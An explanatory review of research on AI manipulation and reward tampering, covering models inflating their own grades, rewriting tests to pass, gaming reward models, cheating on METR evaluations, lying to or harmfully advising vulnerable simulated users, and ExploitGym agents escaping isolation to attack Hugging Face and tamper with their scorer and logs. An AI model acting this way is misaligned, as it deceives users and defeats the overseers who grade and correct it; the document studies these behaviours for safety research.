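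The game handles some gradual manipulation well, because each player takes the later players' choices into account. Suppose the owner can be fresh, charmed or worn down, and being worn down is permanent. Her fresh self values these states at 10, 11 and −100, and her charmed self values them at 10, 11 and 12. A short-sighted agent would charm her to gain 1. In equilibrium, the fresh player knows that the charmed player would choose to be worn down, so she refuses to be charmed.

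Kosoy thought this was a more elegant way to model corruption than her earlier ones, which used either a yes-or-no label or a single number for partial corruption. The table compares the owner's valuations state by state, so unlike a single number, it can show that flattery has spoiled the owner's judgement of flattery but not of kitchen floors. Designers also don't have to say in advance which of the owner's selves is corrupt.

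But the proposal is a sketch, with no learning algorithm or regret bound. Kosoy notes that if all the selves share the same values, the equilibrium condition becomes the standard equation for an optimal policy, so the equilibrium is optimal. When they disagree, an equilibrium can be bad for all of them.

Suppose the owner's morning and evening selves each value any cleaning session at 2, but value the noise at −3 when it occurs in their own session. Each self loses 1 from cleaning in her own session and gains 2 from cleaning in the other's. In equilibrium the robot never cleans, although each self would gain 1 a day if it cleaned in both sessions. The LessWrong post *agents can get stuck in self distrusting equilibria* discusses a related failure, in which an agent's successive selves don't trust one another.

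Kosoy also wanted a delegating version, in which the advisor acts on the values of her current state. The agent would have to infer those values from her behaviour. Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, study this problem for people whose plans can change merely because time passes. Different preferences can lead to the same behaviour, so watching the advisor may not be enough to determine her values.

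### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Designers who want to keep labeling advisors as corrupt or not corrupt need a test for manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds four ideas in existing definitions of manipulation.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so improves its score in training. Such an incentive doesn't always make the influence manipulative. If it did, all three of the robot's methods would be suspect, including the explanation. A maths tutoring program that chooses exercises to improve pupils' results also scores better by changing what they believe, and it has to do so to be useful. Manipulation can also arise without an incentive. A language model can learn it by imitating text from the internet, and even a network with random settings could produce it by extraordinary luck. Still, Carroll,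 Chan and colleagues expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn, so removing them would help.

*Intent* is meant to exclude accidents. On their definition, a system intends a behaviour if people can understand it as planning how that behaviour will serve some objective. So a robot that flatters its owner once while trying actions at random doesn't count as manipulating her. Intention is also central to the philosopher Robert Noggle's account of manipulation, which Werner (2024, *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*) considers the most significant recent one.

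But suppose the robot does no planning, and compliments its owner because training reinforced this when owners gave higher ratings afterwards. The owner's judgement suffers just as much. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that accounts based on a trickster's intentions fit such systems badly, because most people don't think AI systems have intentions, and manipulation can emerge without them. Intent is also hard to establish. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, leaves intent out of its definition of deception because a transcript doesn't reveal it. It defines deception as a material misrepresentation in a conversation, whether stated, implied or created by omission.

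Carroll, Chan and colleagues think that influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation. If someone knows about the influence, they call it persuasion when she accepts it and coercion when she doesn't. Guilt trips are an obvious counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists them, along with constant nagging and threats to sulk, among tactics that one could reasonably call manipulation, yet the target usually sees what is going on. These tactics don't fit the usual definition of coercion either, which is leaving a person only one acceptable choice, because someone who is tired of nagging can still say no. Similarly, if a robot openly plays a sad tune whenever its owner rates it below 0.8, its ratings will soon become less reliable even though it hides nothing.

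Covertness is also a matter of degree. The owner may know the robot is talking to her but not how it chooses its words, or she may know how it chooses them but not how its makers trained it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues doubt there is a general answer to how much she has to know for the influence not to be covert.

The remaining idea, *harm*, doesn't cover manipulation that does good. Making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, largely because people don't bother to change it. Many people welcome the result, even though the default bypasses their deliberation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives another example, a parent who gets a child to eat vegetables by promising a treat.

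Judging harm also requires a baseline. If a recommender system changes a user's politics, the natural comparison is with how they would have changed without it, which could mean with a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no feed. The user might also have become more extreme on their own, and that shift would count as harmless under a baseline of natural change.

True statements can also be used to manipulate, as in the one-sided diary entry. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real crashes.

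### Definitions since 2025

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Recent definitions either combine some of the four tests or use other criteria instead.

*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which concerns robots that adapt to their users, defines manipulation as exploiting people's thoughts or feelings mainly to benefit the system or its designers, rather than to serve the user's "reflective interests". This definition plausibly counts flattery as manipulation when it serves only to raise the robot's ratings. But Bob's problem still arises with habituation, because the owner's reflective interests may change once she gets used to the noise.

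*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) uses three features to identify manipulation: how well hidden the influence is, whether it exploits a weakness, and whether it targets a particular person. Manipulation doesn't need to have all three, so an open guilt trip can count, but whoever applies the scheme has to judge where the boundary lies.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that gets around or weakens a person's ability to reason, whereas rational persuasion offers evidence that she can examine. Flattery therefore counts as manipulation even if night mopping is good for the owner. The paper calls the damage to her reasoning *process harm* and any bad result *outcome harm*. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It is less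 clear whether the paper's definition covers habituation, which changes the owner's reaction to the noise without giving her anything to reason about.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the two kinds of harm separately in nine studies with 10,101 participants. They counted how often a model used manipulative techniques and recorded whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. The frequency of these techniques didn't consistently predict whether people changed. The measure of change also includes the effects of honest persuasion, so a large change isn't in itself evidence of manipulation.

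Benchmarks without human participants have a different weakness. *CogManip* (2026) tests 13 models for 15 manipulative strategies in 1,000 conversations. It uses an AI system as the judge and acknowledges that identifying covert manipulation involves subjective interpretation. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ranked six models by how often they manipulated in each of six settings. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. A model that seldom manipulates in a negotiation may therefore do so often in another task, so designers can't rely on a single score for how manipulative a model is.

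Another possibility is to let users decide. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking them in advance how they would like a system to influence them, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI assistant, gives some evidence about how users would answer afterwards. Users whose value judgements or actions had become distorted, and who often showed regret, gave a thumbs-up less often than average, while those who had adopted false beliefs because of the assistant gave one more often than average. Asking users afterwards may therefore reveal influence they regret, but it is a poor test for false beliefs they still hold.

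## Do trained language models tamper with their supervision?

Much of the theory describes agents that choose whatever brings the most reward, but developers train language models by making behaviour that earned reward more likely. The resulting network may not pursue reward at all, and Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it usually won't. On this view, wireheading is unlikely in trained systems, and anyone who predicts it needs to explain how training would lead a system to pursue reward.

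### What a reward does to a network

Suppose the owner presses a "well done" button each time the robot puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens the computations active in the robot's network at that moment, which deal with rubbish and bins. Later the robot learns what the button does. Turner sees no reason for the robot to press it, because no reward has ever strengthened a thought about the button. A robot that has come to care about binning rubbish has a reason not to press it, because doing so would strengthen button-pressing, so it would bin less rubbish.

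Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this does not mean it will produce systems that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If the bin is the only red object in the house, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim.

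Turner's argument covers only policy-gradient methods, and he had not analysed systems that start out as language models. He allows that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, since reward is common to all the tasks. He also accepts that if a robot hits the button by chance early in training, it will hit it more often, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands what pressing it would do.

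Much of the theory still holds after the concession about early accidents. In the keypad example with coupled ratings, policy gradient trained the robot to jam its keypad, although nothing in the calculation gave it a goal. Reinforcement is therefore enough to produce tampering that a system has already tried and been rewarded for. A system that wanted reward would also look for kinds of tampering it had never tried, and it would change its behaviour when it learned something new about its grader.

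### Letting a model grade itself

Africa and Ting used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to test their claim that tampering wins. They trained the models under three conditions. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. ROUGE, a standard measure, scored each summary by its overlap with a reference summary.

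| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The external score |
| Honest | Yes | The external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from whether the grade controlled the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

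In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. The models greatly overrated their summaries even when they gained nothing by it, and control over their reward raised grade inflation by about 0.37.

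Inflation was only about 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed reward is more attractive on ambiguous tasks, where honest work is less likely to be rewarded. But part of the difference must have a simpler cause. A grade can't exceed 1, so a model with an accuracy of 0.05 can inflate its grades by up to 0.95, while one with an accuracy of 0.75 can inflate them by at most 0.25. On arithmetic, Mistral kept an accuracy of about 0.75 in the Selfgrade condition, which left it little room for inflation, but it still inflated its grades.

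The poor summaries are weaker evidence than they look, because the reward in the Selfgrade condition doesn't depend on the summary and so training couldn't have taught the model to write a better one. The experiment does show that a model can learn to control its reward within a few hundred rounds of ordinary training if its normal outputs can set the reward directly. This is a mild form of tampering, because the designers let the model set the signal by asking it for a number. It doesn't require the model to want reward, so it is compatible with Turner's argument.

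Ignoring the self-grade removed the extra inflation, much as decoupled feedback would. Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands its situation might still inflate its grades to win people's trust, or to influence whether developers deploy it and which data they train on next.

### Rewriting the tests

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) made tampering harder for models to discover. It trained two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, to solve programming problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models could overwrite the tests but were not prompted to.

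Training went through the same three phases in five runs of each model:

1. In about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but they wrote new tests that their own programs couldn't pass.
2. Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems and seldom succeeded.
3. After that, they went back to rewriting, this time with tests that checked nothing, and this soon dominated their behaviour.

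Turner worried about a system that hits the button by accident early in training. These language models had been trained on enough code to try rewriting a test in their first attempts, so their tampering did not depend on an accident.

Whether rewriting took over depended on how much reward the models could earn honestly. If a model's programs compile and it solves a share p of the problems, honest work earns 0.5 + 3p on average, while a successful rewrite earns 3.5. The gap is 2.7 at p = 0.1 and 0.3 at p = 0.9. When Wu and Tang gave the models easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, while the weaker Llama still returned to rewriting. When they limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training step, both models returned to rewriting sooner. This agrees with the dominance argument, in which the gain from tampering is the reward that honest work fails to earn.

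To detect test-rewriting from the model's internal activations, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they expressed taking an illegitimate shortcut, and measured the average difference in activations. They then scored attempts along this direction. Given one attempt that rewrote the tests and one that did not, the rewriting attempt scored higher about 97 per cent of the time. During training, their remedy lowers the reward of attempts with high scores. They report that this suppressed rewriting more robustly than removing the direction from the model's activations while it writes.

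They also say that production systems don't typically give a model write access to its tests, and that removing this access is generally simpler than their remedy. But removing it requires the developer to know that the model has it.

Tampering does more harm if it lasts. Some agents improve themselves by editing their *harness*, the code around a language model that runs its tools and tests. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that later versions of the agent inherit these edits, so one successful act of tampering can distort every later evaluation.

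In an earlier experiment, Denison and colleagues (2024) studied whether models progress from flattery, a milder form of misbehaviour, to tampering with their reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that the experiment used a carefully designed sequence of training tasks and found tampering only in very rare cases. Wu and Tang's models tampered far more often, but they earned reward for it throughout training, so their high rates are weak evidence of how readily a model would progress from other misbehaviour to tampering.

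### Scoring well on a weak test

Models can also game a weak grader without tampering with it. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models from three families this way and checked the results with two separate "gold" reward models that stood in for true quality. Between 41 and 66 per cent of the improvement in the training score did not appear in the gold score.

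Neither of the reward models used in training checked facts. One rewarded confident detail, and models trained on it invented details in 97 to 100 per cent of test questions about things that don't exist. The other rewarded displays of diligence, and models trained on it deflected 67 to 98 per cent of factual questions. In both cases the bad habit matched the reward model's bias, as one would expect from reinforcement alone. Wang and colleagues also found a first sign that models can learn to stay just below the threshold that triggers an audit.

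Weak tests also affect people who only want to measure a model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the evaluation or uses strategies the task forbids. In some runs, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores the runs in which it cheated.

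| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Its standard method counts runs with cheating as failures, but a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. Excluding those runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

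The evaluation doesn't train the model, so the model must have already had the tendency to cheat or picked it up from the instructions. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often the model cheats. It found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR would be more worried by a later model that seemed to cheat much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

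Learning to exploit tests may change how a model behaves elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 experiments by MacDiarmid and others in which training on open reward hacking made models misbehave more in unrelated situations. *Inoculation prompting* tells the model during training that the exploit is allowed, so using it doesn't teach the model to defy its instructions. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still have unwanted effects on later behaviour.

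### Learning which users to mislead

A model graded by a person can raise its score by manipulating that person. Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards the highly rated ones and away from the badly rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated model.

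| Setting | What pleases the simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Hearing that the booking worked, although the booking tool fails | To lie, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a harmful action | A good experience after taking the action | To leave out the drawbacks |
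| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The model rarely behaved this way before training, except in the advice setting, and it learned to do so within a few rounds. Larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

Not every real user rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with two kinds of user. When only 2 per cent were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave harmful advice almost only to them, while answering the rest appropriately. Vulnerable users were not protected by being rare, because the model could respond to each kind of user separately, and its advice to the 2 per cent didn't affect its ratings from the other 98 per cent.

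This also makes the problem hard to find. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change after training, and with 2 per cent of users vulnerable, the difference disappeared entirely. The researchers then tried two remedies:

- They mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even when it made up three-quarters of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on the safety tests.
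- They had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped. In the booking setting it stopped the lying, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to spot.

Williams and colleagues also asked trained models to reason in writing before they answered. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and only rarely showed an openly harmful motive. If we take this reasoning at face value, training strengthened the harmful advice and the justifications followed, without the model pursuing high ratings. This is close to what Turner would predict. But Williams and colleagues point out that written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's answer.

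The users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, training was too unstable to make the models noticeably more harmful. So the experiments don't test whether a model would gradually wear down an advisor.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest case of agents trying to work out how people will score them comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and recover a secret string as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk,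 Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings without doing the tasks. But they had read the benchmark's paper, and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that got a string without doing the task. Much of what they did next was an attempt to get around this check. They tried to make their cheating look legitimate and to interfere with the scorer and the logs. They joined the attack on Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

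As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the check didn't exist. An agent could have got a perfect score by handing in the string it already had.

The mistake shows that the agents were acting on a belief about the scorer. A system that only repeated what had earned reward before would have had no reason to respond to a paragraph in a paper. The episode also resembles the experiment with the card and the camera, except that here some agents gave up their own tasks so that hundreds of others could learn about the scorer.

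That self-sacrifice is hard to reconcile with the idea that each agent was maximising its own score. The agents also seemed generally inclined to help one another, and one researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration with other agents. The investigation did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

The agents exploited a weak test when they worked out the secret strings, and they tried to tamper with the signal when they targeted the scorer and logs. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool outputs that agents had deliberately falsified, but all the cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials. The investigators did not see any agent successfully alter the original records afterwards. There was little sign that the agents manipulated people, and Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that they only rarely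 seemed motivated to deceive humans. A typical example of the worst cases was a malicious code change with a misleading description.

The transcripts were too long for people to read in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The same model accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity in the incident. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and they couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

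### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The incident suggests that agents can act on beliefs about a scorer, but it can't show whether training caused this. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether it does. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect from outside because a model that does what its developers want and one that seeks reward behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

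They separated the two as follows:

1. They took two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another.
3. They trained the other copy on documents that swapped the two preferences.
4. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used a given style.

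If each copy follows the preference that its documents assign to the grader, the grader's wishes are outweighing the users'. An earlier version of the test failed because it gave the model only one party's preference. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want it too, and adopted it. When the documents gave the parties opposing preferences, the test correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please.

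Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to saved versions of o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor to be honest and can finish the job only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
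|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the earlier version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. The late version broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time even without the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty is what lowered that rate, which suggests that the model's honesty depended on the grader. Some of the fall probably has another cause, because documents about honesty may make any model more honest. In the earlier version, both sets of documents reduced the rate of broken promises.

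The coding tasks showed the same trend. On average across 14 evaluations, the late versions favoured the grader over users and developers more strongly than the early ones did, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat had an even larger effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

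These results count against a broad reading of Turner's argument, since continued reinforcement made a model give more weight to what its grader rewards. But they fit the exceptions he allowed for, because o3 started as a language model and trained on many tasks that had little in common except a grader. Turner's own test is also stricter, since he calls a system a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Højmark and colleagues print one transcript that comes close. The user asks for an odd number, a visible note shows that the grader rewards even ones, and the model disregards the user. However, they picked this transcript as a striking example, so it doesn't show that the model does this reliably.

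Models' reasoning provides similar evidence, but it is harder to interpret. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) study metagaming, their term for reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen. OpenAI's account of the study reports that metagaming increased during capabilities training in o3 and newer models. A sceptical post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, quotes their statement that successful reward hacking remained very rare during the same training, so a model can evidently think more about its grader without cheating more often.

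A model can also act on its grader without mentioning it. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on the internal activity of Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, which suggests that the representation was helping it score well.

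The method doesn't reveal why a model follows its grader. Approval may be the model's goal in itself, or a way to keep developers from altering some other goal it has. In both cases, as long as the model believed a grader was present, it would pass the same tests as a model that shares its developers' aims. The two motives should lead to different behavior once the model believes no one is grading it, but a test that works by changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards can't show that behavior.
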